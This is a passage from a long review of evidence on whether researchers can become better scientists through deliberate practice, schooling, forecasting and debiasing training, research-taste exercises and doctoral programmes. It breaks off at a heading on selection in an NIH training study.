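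The second review is the better guide for a healthy researcher because it studies healthy people and accounts for the control groups. Its final figure depends on a statistical correction that can go too far when trials differ as much as these do, so a small benefit is still quite possible, though a large one is unlikely. Exercise has other health benefits, and it may help people who sleep badly or feel low to think better by easing those problems.

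The evidence on meditation is similar. *The Effect of Mindfulness-Based Programs on Cognitive Function in Adults* (Whitfield, Barnhofer and colleagues, 2022) pooled randomised trials of courses that train people to keep their attention on the present moment. The courses improved cognition by 0.15 standard deviations overall and working memory by 0.23. They did better than doing nothing, but not significantly better than other activities.

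## Does deliberate practice make better scientists?

Deliberate practice, unlike memory drills, works directly on the skill a person wants to improve. Practice can make people much better at particular tasks, including some that scientists do. It is much less clear whether practice makes someone a better scientist overall, because the main studies of expertise did not train researchers and then judge their research.

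### The violinists

*The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) defines deliberate practice as activities designed specifically to improve someone's current performance. Ideally, a teacher finds the student's weaknesses and sets exercises to correct them. The student then concentrates on one exercise, sees at once how each attempt went, and tries again.

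Ordinary work offers few chances to practise a particular weakness. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face between five and 15 pitches, of which one or two test that weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter could face several hundred. Experience alone can therefore leave people well below their best. Ericsson and his colleagues describe typesetters with about ten years' experience who improved by 58 to 97 per cent over 20 weeks when a bonus scheme rewarded faster work.

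The best-known evidence for deliberate practice comes from a music academy in West Berlin. Professors nominated violin students who might become international soloists, and ten took part. The comparison groups were ten good violinists from the same department and ten students training mainly to be music teachers. All thirty estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since they took up the violin. By age 18, the best group had practised for an estimated average of 7,410 hours, the good group for 5,301 and the future teachers for 3,420.

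From this and a similar study of pianists, Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely explain differences in skill, even among experts. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell later turned the idea into the "10,000-hour rule". But the theory explains little about original research, because a teacher can't set exercises for a discovery that nobody has made. Ericsson and colleagues treat eminent achievement as a separate phase, in which people go beyond what their teachers know.

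### How much of the difference does practice explain?

*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. Total hours of practice correlated with performance at 0.35. The square of that correlation, 12 per cent, is the share of the variation in performance associated with differences in practice. This share varied greatly between fields.

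| Field | Results pooled | Participants | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 1,291 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Music | 28 | 1,259 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Sports | 60 | 2,633 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Education | 51 | 5,631 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Professions | 7 | 321 | 0.05 | Under 1% |

The last row looks discouraging because research is a profession, but it is also by far the least certain. The correlation's margin of error, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.15 to 0.25, so practice could explain as much as 6 per cent of the differences or none.

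### The dispute over what counts

Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, replied that much of this was not deliberate practice. They require a qualified teacher who tailors the training to one person, a goal the trainee can picture, immediate feedback, and repeated attempts that gradually approach the goal. They call it purposeful practice when people design such exercises for themselves, and naive practice when people simply do the job or play the game. When they kept only studies they thought had properly measured performance and either deliberate or purposeful practice, practice explained 29 per cent of the variance in performance, or 61 per cent after a correction for measurement error.

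The correction assumes that random errors in people's memories and in the performance tests had hidden more than half of the link. But memory errors can also make a link look stronger, if successful people remember practising more than they did. The 2014 meta-analysis shows some sign of this. Practice explained 20 per cent of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past, 12 per cent when they used questionnaires, and 5 per cent when people or computers logged the hours at the time. If memory errors were just random, the logs should have produced the strongest link. However, the logged studies may have differed in other ways, and the Berlin violinists overestimated their current practice by similar amounts in every group.

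*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019), published two months before Ericsson and Harwell's paper, reported a repeat of the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know the study's purpose.

| Hours of practice alone by age 18 | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
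|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

The best group of violinists had not practised more than the good group. One member of the best group had practised for only 3,978 hours, less than the average for the weakest group. Group differences accounted for 26 per cent of the variance in practice hours, compared with 48 per cent in the original study.

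Macnamara and Maitra asked separately about practice designed by a teacher, which is central to Ericsson and Harwell's definition. It distinguished the groups no better than solitary practice did. They note that Ericsson's own papers are inconsistent about whether a teacher is necessary. With 13 people in each group, their study can't show that practice makes no difference among the best players, but it is evidence against the claim that practice explains nearly everything.

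The narrower definition of deliberate practice doesn't make the theory more promising for science. Violin teachers have had centuries to work out which exercises help, but there is no comparable set of exercises for making discoveries. If Ericsson and Harwell are right, the figure of under 1 per cent for professions is little evidence of how much good practice could help a scientist. Their own figure of 29 per cent is also little evidence, because it comes largely from fields where people already know how to practise.

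### Why variance explained is not the gain from practising

Both sides argue about how much of the difference in performance between people is associated with practice. That can be very different from how much a particular person would improve by practising, which is what someone deciding whether to practise needs to know.

Suppose every 100 hours of practice raises anyone's score on a test of statistical skill by 4 points. Other factors, such as education and talent, also make scores vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Everyone in one department has practiced a similar amount, while the amounts vary widely in another.

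| | Similar amounts of practice | Widely varying amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of hours practised | 50 hours | 250 hours |
| Spread in scores due to practice | 2 points | 10 points |
| Spread in scores due to everything else | 10 points | 10 points |
| Variance explained by practice | 2² ÷ (2² + 10²) = 4% | 10² ÷ (10² + 10²) = 50% |
| Gain from 500 more hours | 20 points | 20 points |

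Practice works equally well in both departments. In the first, differences in practice explain only 4 per cent of the variance in scores, the same share as for education in the meta-analysis, yet 500 more hours of practice would raise a person's score by about two standard deviations. So a low share of variance explained is weak evidence that practice is useless.

A high correlation between practice hours and skill is also weak evidence that practice works. Children who find the violin easy may enjoy it more, attract better teachers and practise longer, while those who struggle give up. Hours and skill would then rise together even if practice did less than it seemed to. More accurate records of past hours would not solve this problem. Ericsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design their studies to test whether the most talented people practise more.

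Ericsson and colleagues cite research in which students were randomly assigned to a personal tutor or an ordinary class. The average tutored student did better than 98 per cent of the students in the ordinary class. This exceptionally large effect is good evidence that individual teaching with feedback can cause improvement. But these students were learning established material, and their tutors already knew the answers.

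None of these works reports a trial that assigned researchers to deliberate practice and then measured the quality of their research. The 2014 meta-analysis consists entirely of correlations between practice and performance. So this literature has not tested whether deliberate practice makes better scientists.

### How Nobel laureates developed

A recent review suggests that the very best scientists may not have specialised early, though the theory implies they would have. The review, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), combined data on 34,839 top performers in science, music, sport, chess and other professions. Two of its four authors, Hambrick and Macnamara, also worked on the 2014 meta-analysis.

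The 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less citation impact early in their careers than 1,595 nominees who never won. Compared with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award, 45 German laureates were less likely to have had a scholarship as students and took longer to become professors. The laureates' early progress was slower by 0.41 standard deviations, and they had done more study and work in other disciplines or outside science, by 0.58 standard deviations. Research on hot streaks found that scientists' most successful periods tended to follow several years of work in other areas.

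Güllich and colleagues suggest three explanations. People who try several fields may find one that suits them better, may become better at learning, or may avoid burning out or getting stuck in work they dislike. The review does not test any of these explanations.

It also doesn't show that practice holds scientists back, because none of its data sets on scientists recorded how many hours people had practised in their own field. The evidence that top performers had practised less in their speciality comes from athletes and from opera composers, whose operas tended to be less successful the more they had already written in the same genre.

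The slow start may be an illusion created by comparing only successful people, a criticism Michel Nivard makes in a passage quoted in the Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (Punditokraterne, 2025). A hypothetical field of 1,000 scientists shows how this could happen.

| | Small discovery later | Large discovery later |
|---|---|---|
| Strong early record | 100 | 100 |
| Weak early record | 700 | 100 |

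In this example, a strong start helps, because half of the strong starters make a large discovery, compared with one in eight of the others. If anyone with either a strong early record or a large discovery wins a national prize, and everyone with a large discovery also wins an international one, then only half of the international winners had a strong early record, compared with all of those who won only the national prize. A study of prizewinners would conclude that the best scientists tend to start slowly, even though a slow start made a large discovery less likely.

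Güllich and colleagues argue that two other statistical problems, the narrow range of ability among top performers and regression to the mean, could not turn a positive relationship into a negative one. The example shows that selection can. *Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on the same problem, reports such reversals in simulations and finds similar patterns in data from chess and athletics. It is unclear how much of the difference between laureates and other prizewinners comes from selection. The review is a reason to doubt that time spent in another field is wasted, but it is a poor basis for advising an established researcher to change fields.

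### When experience teaches good judgement

People can learn from practice only if the results show them what they did right or wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when this happens. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions can be badly wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were often excellent. They largely agreed, and Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a wider consensus that such expertise develops only under certain conditions.

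Kahneman and Klein identify two conditions for developing reliable intuition. The environment must be regular enough that some signs reliably go with some outcomes, and people need long practice with quick, clear feedback to learn those signs. Nurses caring for newborn babies meet both. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, because they had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones were ill. Political experts making long-term forecasts meet neither, and in one large study they did no better than ordinary newspaper readers.

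Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

The 2014 meta-analysis is consistent with the first condition. Practice explained 24 per cent of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 per cent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 per cent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft.

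A review cited by Kahneman and Klein lists physicists, mathematicians and astronomers among the professions in which people develop real expertise. But someone can be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. In a study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, experienced methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition. A physicist may be excellent at solving equations and no better than a colleague at guessing which line of research will succeed. Confidence is a poor guide to where a person's expertise lies, because a wrong intuition can feel as convincing as a right one.

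### Which parts of research can people practise?

Research includes activities at both extremes. The ratings in the last column are rough judgements based on Kahneman and Klein's conditions, not measurements.

| Activity | How soon the result comes | How clearly it reveals a mistake | Scope for practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | Seconds or minutes | Clearly, if the tests are good | High |
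| Proving known theorems | Minutes or hours | Clearly, with a solution or a proof checker | High |
| Choosing a sample size | Minutes | Clearly, if the researcher does the calculation | High |
| Writing papers | Days or weeks | Partly, because readers disagree | Moderate |
| Designing and interpreting experiments | Days or months | Partly, because a failure may be due to the idea, the code or chance | Moderate |
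| Choosing a research programme | Years | Poorly, because nobody sees how the alternatives would have turned out | Low |

Proving a new theorem is harder to practise than proving a known one. A checker can confirm that a finished proof is correct, but someone who has been stuck for a month can't use it to find out whether their approach will eventually work or whether the theorem is worth proving.

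Choosing a research programme is the hardest skill to learn through practice, partly because people do it so rarely and partly because luck makes it hard to tell whether they chose well. In the Q model of physicists' careers, luck varies so much that if one kind of project tended to attract 50 per cent more citations than another, a physicist would need to write about 90 papers of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing, and few people write that many in a lifetime.

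Feedback can also mislead scientists in the way it misled the typhoid doctor. If a senior scientist gives a favourite idea the best students and most of the money, that idea will probably produce more papers than the alternatives. The scientist may then see the papers as confirming their judgement, although nobody has tested it.

### Practising when feedback takes months

One alignment researcher, who worked mainly on mathematical questions, wanted to use deliberate practice but could not see how, because feedback on research takes so long and researchers often don't know what the right decision was even afterwards. One option was to practise parts of research instead, by solving physics and mathematics problems or publishing a piece of writing every week. But the researcher doubted that solving problems was worth the time it would take from research, or that weekly comments on writing would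 come quickly enough.

It is reasonable to doubt whether practice is worth the time, because the benefit of practising one part of research depends on how much of the week that part takes up. Suppose someone spends ten hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and 100 hours of practice would let them do the same work in half the time. They would save five hours a week and recover the time spent practising in 20 weeks. If they spent the saved hours on research as productively as before, their output would rise by about 14 per cent. That gain would be well worth having, but their output would rise by only a third even if writing code took no time at all.

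Another contributor to the debate thought researchers should start with a detailed description of the desired result, not with textbook problems, and work backwards to a step that seems achievable now. This would at least direct practice towards skills the project needs. It works less well when nobody can yet describe what a solution would look like, which is often the case in alignment research.

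A third suggestion was that researchers defer too much to others. If they trusted their own impressions enough to build and test ideas, they could learn from their mistakes without waiting for someone else's verdict. Ericsson and Harwell's account of music offers some support for this, since trained players constantly compare the sound they make with the sound they want. But teachers have usually spent years correcting a musician's ear. A researcher whose judgement has never been corrected in this way could become more confident in bad ideas.

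Researchers can get the benefit with less of the risk by recording a prediction before each experiment. Suppose an alignment researcher thinks a new training method will make a language model less likely to deceive users. They could write down how large a reduction they expect, try the method on a small model that afternoon, and compare the result with the prediction. Repeating this over a year could provide dozens of corrections instead of one or two. Forecasting courses and research-taste exercises build on the same idea.

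These corrections would still be imperfect, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a larger one. A mentor can also comment on a plan within days, before the results arrive. But the mentor learned to judge which projects will succeed from the same slow and unreliable feedback, so a student may learn to satisfy the mentor without getting better at choosing projects.

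## Can scientific reasoning, forecasting and research judgement be taught?

Courses in statistics and forecasting have a better record than memory drills. Adults who take these courses get better at problems the lessons did not cover. But psychologists have mostly measured the benefit with written questions and predictions about world politics, so it is uncertain how much the courses improve people's research.

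### Schooling and intelligence

Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so comparing people with more and less schooling cannot show whether school raises intelligence. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 142 estimates, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that dealt with this selection effect.

| Study design | Who is compared | Gain per extra year |
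|---|---|---|
| Earlier test scores | People with similar scores when young but different amounts of education afterwards | 1.2 IQ points |
| School reforms | People who had to stay at school longer because the law changed, and people who did not | 2.1 IQ points |
| School-entry birthdays | Children of nearly the same age in different school years, because their birthdays fall on either side of a cutoff date | 5.2 IQ points |

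The estimate based on birthdays is the largest but the least relevant to adults. It comes from children aged about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that checked whether these children's gains lasted into adulthood. They also gained more on tests of taught subjects, such as reading and arithmetic (6.2 points), than on other tests (3.8 points).

The reform studies are more persuasive because a new law keeps everyone at school, not just the brightest. When Norway added two years of compulsory schooling, young men's scores on a military intelligence test rose by about 3.7 points for each extra year. Across the reform studies, the benefit was no smaller at about age 70 than at 18.

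These gains may not extend to someone who already has a doctorate. Raising the school-leaving age affects only people who would otherwise have left early, and the benefit may shrink with each extra year of education. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether it does. The estimate of 1.2 IQ points per year is probably the best guide for researchers, since it covers the full range of education, including university. If the benefit did not shrink, two more years of study would add 2.4 points, which would raise research output by about 0.05 standard deviations under the generous assumptions used earlier. That gain is too small to justify two years of study unless the person also learns something directly useful.

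### What graduate students learn about evidence

A course's content can matter more than its length. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, tested students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan when they started graduate school and again two years later. One question was why the leading baseball batter often averages about .450 after two weeks, although nobody has ever kept that up for a whole season. The best answer is that a very high early average may be partly luck. Stress and better pitching are tempting but wrong explanations for the later drop.

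Psychology and medical students improved substantially on questions like this and on ones about control groups, but law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. Having taken the test before does not explain the gains, because other medical and law students who took it twice, six weeks apart, scored no better the second time.

The pattern fits what each course taught. Psychology students learned statistics and had to think about control groups in their own research, while medical students learned to weigh unreliable test results. Chemistry students encountered little of either in their first two years. At the University of California, Los Angeles, third-year students in the social branches of psychology answered 64 per cent of the statistical questions correctly, compared with 41 per cent for first-year students. The corresponding figures for chemistry students were 34 and 29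 per cent. The psychology groups had only 15 and 17 students.

Law, medical and psychology students at Michigan also got better at a kind of logic problem. In one example, an airport official must check that every passenger entering the country has been vaccinated against cholera. Each passenger's form shows "entering" or "in transit" on one side and a list of vaccinations on the other. The official needs to turn over the forms that say "entering" and those whose lists leave out cholera, but many people choose the wrong ones. Lehman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which a course in formal logic did not help people solve such problems, but a brief lesson on how obligations work did. People seem to learn a rule more easily when it builds on a way of reasoning they already use.

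The courses probably caused much of the improvement. Students chose their own subjects, so those who chose psychology might have improved anyway, but among the students who took both tests, those in the four subjects started with similar statistical scores, and their gains closely matched what they were taught. The test included problems about topics outside the courses, such as baseball, so this is better evidence of transfer than anything from memory training. A researcher who trained in a field with little statistics and now runs noisy experiments could gain a good deal from such a course, though someone with a doctorate in psychology has probably had most of the benefit already.

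### An hour of forecasting training

The strongest evidence that adults can learn better judgement comes from a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had five university groups compete to predict world events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers in one of these groups to forecast with or without a 45-minute lesson first, and to work alone or in a team.

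The lesson taught people to begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. One question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea within four months. Such clashes had happened in roughly 20 per cent of four-month periods, so the best forecasters started near 20 per cent and lowered their estimate as weeks passed without one. The lesson also taught people to average estimates from different sources, such as polls and expert panels, and to watch for overconfidence.

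The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all the possible outcomes:

Brier score = sum of (probability given − result)², where the result is 1 for the outcome that happened and 0 for the others

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 2, and a forecast of 50 per cent on a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. Someone who gave the clash a 20 per cent chance, and therefore gave peace an 80 per cent chance, would have scored as follows:

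- No clash: (0.2 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² = 0.08
- Clash: (0.2 − 1)² + (0.8 − 0)² = 1.28

The clash did happen, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone. A sensible forecast can score badly on one question, so only an average over many questions shows whether training helps.

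The table gives average scores from the tournament's second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. Lower scores are better.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

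In the middle two weeks, compared with untrained people working alone, people scored about 8 per cent better if they had taken the lesson, 18 per cent better if they worked in a team, and 28 per cent better if they did both. Team members shared news and criticised one another's reasons, and those who commented more tended to forecast better. The organisers had also taught the teams how to work together, so the benefit did not come from conversation alone.

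The superforecasters scored about twice as well as untrained people working alone, but this was largely because of how the organisers chose them. They were the top 2 per cent of forecasters from the first year, and the organisers put them in elite teams. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, describe this as the winning strategy. The superforecasters' scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year scores had been mostly luck. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 predictions per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Because the organisers did not randomly assign top forecasters to elite or ordinary teams, nobody can tell how much the elite teams added to the talent and effort of their members.

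*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that lessons of less than an hour improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent, and that the benefit held up over four years of tournaments. The gain was roughly 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations of the scores across forecasters, which is large for so little teaching. Forecasting in an earlier year did not by itself make people significantly more accurate.

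Trained forecasters still outperformed untrained ones at the end of each season, eight to ten months after the lesson. People could reread the material during the season, and the organisers rewrote it between seasons, so this does not show that one lesson works for years.

The volunteers were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), and almost two thirds of those in the 2014 paper had some postgraduate training. So the lesson probably did more than correct mistakes that researchers would never make. The volunteers were also predicting real events, which is a more demanding test than a quiz on the lesson. But the lesson specifically taught forecasting, and the tournament did not measure whether people became better at their own jobs.

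### Does debiasing training carry over to real decisions?

Debiasing lessons teach people to notice common errors of judgement, such as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials among students. In the 41 trials that measured how often students made these errors, the average improvement was 0.26 standard deviations. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of biased results, and Swaryandini and colleagues could not tell whether the benefit extended beyond the kinds of task the lessons targeted.

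A test at a French business school came closer to a real decision. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) had students play a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. Between episodes, the game showed players where they had been biased and gave them practice problems. In one problem, a cook replaced sugar with honey, added two other unusual ingredients, and the cake turned out well. To find out whether the honey was responsible, the cook should bake the cake again with sugar and keep everything else the same.

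In a separate class, the students had to decide whether a motor-racing team should race on a cold day. The case was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without failures. Only students who compared the two could see that an engine would almost certainly fail in the cold. Among students who had already played the game, 58.8 per cent wrongly chose to race, compared with 72.2 per cent of those who had not yet played. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally gave the relative reduction as 29 per cent in its abstract, but the corrected abstract gives 19 per cent, which matches these figures.

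Nobody had told the students that the game and the case were connected, so they had to recognise the error without a prompt. But they had chosen their own training dates, and those who trained earlier also scored slightly higher on a test of careful thinking. This self-selection probably does not explain the whole result, because the difference was larger (48 against 73 per cent) among students who played within three days of the case. The case was still a classroom exercise, and most of the trained students got it wrong.

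In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied professionals who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government. After a 40-minute session based on the same motor-racing case, the analysts showed less confirmation bias on a questionnaire. They improved about as much as a group of master's students, so their expertise did not stop them from benefiting. But everyone took the training, so some of the improvement could have come from answering similar questions twice. The questionnaire also did not measure whether the analysts' real risk assessments became more accurate.

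Longer teaching may have larger effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared students in a semester-long critical thinking class with students in other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, asked students to commit to the rule, and then gave them harder cases for the rest of the semester. Students learned the line "If something impresses, it probably regresses" to help them remember regression to the mean.

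The class reduced four of the five errors it targeted by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and the benefit remained 16 months later on a survey with new questions. It did not reduce the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely. Students chose their own classes, and the outcome was again a survey about the rules they had learned. Even so, two of those rules apply directly to research. One is that a correlation alone does not establish a cause, and the other is that the time already spent on a project is not in itself a reason to continue it.

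### Creativity training

Creativity courses appear to work about as well as debiasing lessons, but the evidence is weaker than the average effect suggests. *The Impact of Creativity Training on Creative Performance*, a meta-analysis covering five decades of studies, found an average improvement of 0.53 standard deviations, which fell to between 0.29 and 0.32 after correcting for publication bias. The median study had 53 participants, and a study of that size with two equal groups would miss a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations about four times in five.

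In a typical creativity test, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick, a task close to the brainstorming that many courses teach. Researchers seldom lack ideas, and listing more of them does not help them judge which one is worth a year of work.

### Can people learn research taste?

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, accepts that talent matters but argues that research taste is largely learned. He compares learning it to training a neural network, which needs many examples. Because researchers get feedback on few projects, he suggests getting more examples from mentors and published papers, and learning more from each one by guessing the answer before seeing it. He also warns that people tend to become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are any good.

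Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, suggests ways to get this extra feedback in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021). In one exercise, a researcher lists ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they disagree about. In another, the researcher watches for others trying the same ideas and compares their results with what the researcher expected.

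| Idea | Researcher's rating | Mentor's rating | Result a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a new test of honesty for language models | 9 | 4 | Another group tried it, and the scores almost matched those of an existing test |
| Check whether an old method for detecting deception works on new models | 5 | 8 | A colleague found that it failed, and explained why |
| Train a model on stories about honest machines | 8 | 3 | Another group found a large improvement |
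| Combine two existing monitoring methods | 6 | 6 | Nobody tried it |

The researcher writes down their own ratings before seeing the mentor's, so that they cannot persuade themselves later that they had agreed. The two then discuss their largest disagreements first. The mentor may explain that most new honesty tests end up measuring the same thing, a lesson the researcher can apply to other ideas. A year later, the results show that the mentor was right about the first two ideas and wrong about the third.

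That last step matters because mentors can be wrong. In comments that Olah includes, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy says that most of his mistakes came from listening to mentors' criticism, and that people initially dismissed most of his best ideas. Olah sees some truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice. Later results can help settle such disagreements, but only for ideas that somebody tried. If people mostly try ideas that look promising to them, the researcher will seldom learn that an idea everyone rejected was good.

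Olah and Nanda's direct evidence for these exercises is their own experience. Olah believes that similar exercises helped him and the occasional person he mentored, but calls himself "hardly an expert". Neither compares people who did the exercises with similar people who did not, and young researchers usually improve with experience anyway. The forecasting trials offer some indirect support, since they show that a little teaching can improve judgement about uncertain events, but choosing a project also means judging whether the answer would matter.

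### Scoring predictions about experiments

Researchers who record a prediction before each experiment could use the Brier score to measure how accurate their predictions are. Each prediction would need to give the probability of a result that anyone could check later, such as "the new method will cut deceptive answers by at least a fifth".

Suppose someone gives 20 experiments an 80 per cent chance of success and 11 succeed. Each success scores 0.08 and each failure 1.28, for an average of 0.62. That is worse than the 0.5 they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent. If 80 per cent were correct, 11 or fewer experiments would succeed in only about one in 100 such sets. They can therefore be fairly sure they are overconfident, and can use their own success rate of 55 per cent as the base rate for the next prediction.

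People could improve their prediction scores by running only experiments with obvious results. Mellers and colleagues had a similar problem because their forecasters chose which questions to answer, so they compared each forecaster's score with other people's scores on the same question. A research group could do the same by having several colleagues predict the result of each experiment. Discussing the predictions might also help, since teamwork improved forecasts more than the lesson did.

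Researchers can accurately predict the result of an experiment and still produce a result that nobody needs, so they could also rate in advance how useful each possible result would be. Experts who have not seen those ratings could then judge the finished work. To test whether keeping a record of predictions and ratings improves research, a trial could randomly assign half of a group of researchers to keep one for a year, then have the same experts compare both halves' next projects.

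## Do doctoral training, mentors and research placements make better researchers?

Researchers learn most of their work by doing it alongside more experienced people. Two or three years of this can probably improve a scientific career a great deal, but there is no clear evidence that a few days or weeks of preparation have a lasting benefit. It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from better research skills, because training also brings contacts, better jobs and the desire to stay in research.

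### Boot camps for doctoral students

Many American universities offer new doctoral students a boot camp of two days to two weeks, or a bridge programme of four to eight weeks, in skills such as statistics, programming and scientific writing. Students usually say they valued the experience. Feldon, Jeong and colleagues checked whether these students also became better at research in *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (2017).

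Feldon and colleagues followed 294 doctoral students in the life sciences at 53 US institutions for two years, 48 of whom had attended a boot camp or bridge programme. Each student submitted a research report or proposal they had written alone before starting the doctorate, and another at the end of each of the first two years. Two biologists scored each piece without knowing who had written it, on skills such as framing testable hypotheses, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from data. The researchers also checked the students' publications and surveyed their confidence and sense of belonging.

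None of the 115 comparisons showed a statistically significant benefit from attending the programmes. Two or four comparisons were statistically significant, depending on which background differences the analysis adjusted for, but all of them favoured students who had not attended. Chance alone would produce about six significant results. Attendees did no better even on the skills the programmes taught most often, such as data analysis and experimental design.

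The study was observational, so the programmes could have attracted weaker students and helped them catch up. Feldon and colleagues partly dealt with this by adjusting for undergraduate research experience and by measuring each student's progress from their first piece of writing. A bigger limitation is the small number of students who attended. A rough formula gives the smallest effect that the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting:

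smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(1/48 + 1/246) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations

A gain of that size would move a median student to about the 67th percentile, which is a lot to expect from a week or two of teaching. If the true effect were 0.2, the study would fail to detect it about three times in four. The study is therefore good evidence against a large lasting benefit but weak evidence against a small one.

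The Carpentries, which teaches researchers programming and data skills in two-day workshops, published a reply. In *When Do Workshops Work?*, Word accepts that people learn more when the same teaching is spread over several weeks, but points out that many working researchers cannot get a longer course. Word also objects that the study combined programmes with different aims, so the average could hide a benefit from one kind.

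There is some support for this objection, because only 21 of the 48 students had been taught academic writing. If that teaching had raised their writing scores by half a standard deviation, the average for all 48 would have risen by only 0.22 standard deviations, and the study would have had about a 70% chance of missing the difference.

Word's other main objection is that the students who skipped the boot camps later learned much of the same material during their doctorates. A student who learned to program in the first week might have been ahead for several months, but the study would not have detected this if the others caught up by the end of the year. A working researcher with no other chance to learn programming might keep the advantage for longer.

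The Carpentries' own evidence is encouraging but weak. In a survey of 530 people, 77 per cent said they had become more confident with the tools they learned, and 54 per cent said they had made their analyses more reproducible. But the survey had no comparison group, and people who gained a lot from a workshop may have been more likely to respond.

### Research training during the Vietnam War

A much longer programme produced the most impressive results. During the Vietnam War, young American doctors could do their military service by spending two or three years as researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The war made these positions very popular, even among doctors who had never planned to become researchers.

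Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, traced the careers of 3,075 male medical graduates who applied to an NIH training programme between 1965 and 1975. All of them had passed a first screening and gone to the NIH for interviews. They compared the 1,929 who joined the programme with the 1,146 who did not, which was possible only because an archivist had found the second group's index cards at the National Archives in 2015.

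The applicants who joined had stronger academic records than those who didn't, so Azoulay and colleagues estimated each applicant's chance of joining and gave more weight to those whose outcome was less likely. Suppose 100 applicants had records that gave them an 80 per cent chance, and 80 joined. Each of the 80 would count as 1.25 people and each of the other 20 as five, so both groups would represent 100 people with equally good records.

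| Outcome | Joined | Did not join | Estimated effect after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job focused on research | 69% | 46% | 17 percentage points higher |
| First job in academia | 76% | 57% | 11 percentage points higher |
| Publications over a career | 77.8 | 37.3 | 64% more |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | Odds 1.77 times as high |

The research elite here means people who won a Nobel Prize or one of a few other major honours and awards. Seven people who had joined the programme won Nobel Prizes, and none of the others did.

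The programme raised people's chance of choosing a research-focused job by 17 percentage points from 46 per cent, which is a large change for two or three years of training. This makes the chance about 1.4 times as high. Azoulay and colleagues say that people became twice as likely to choose such a job, but that figure describes the change in the odds.

### Could selection explain the difference?

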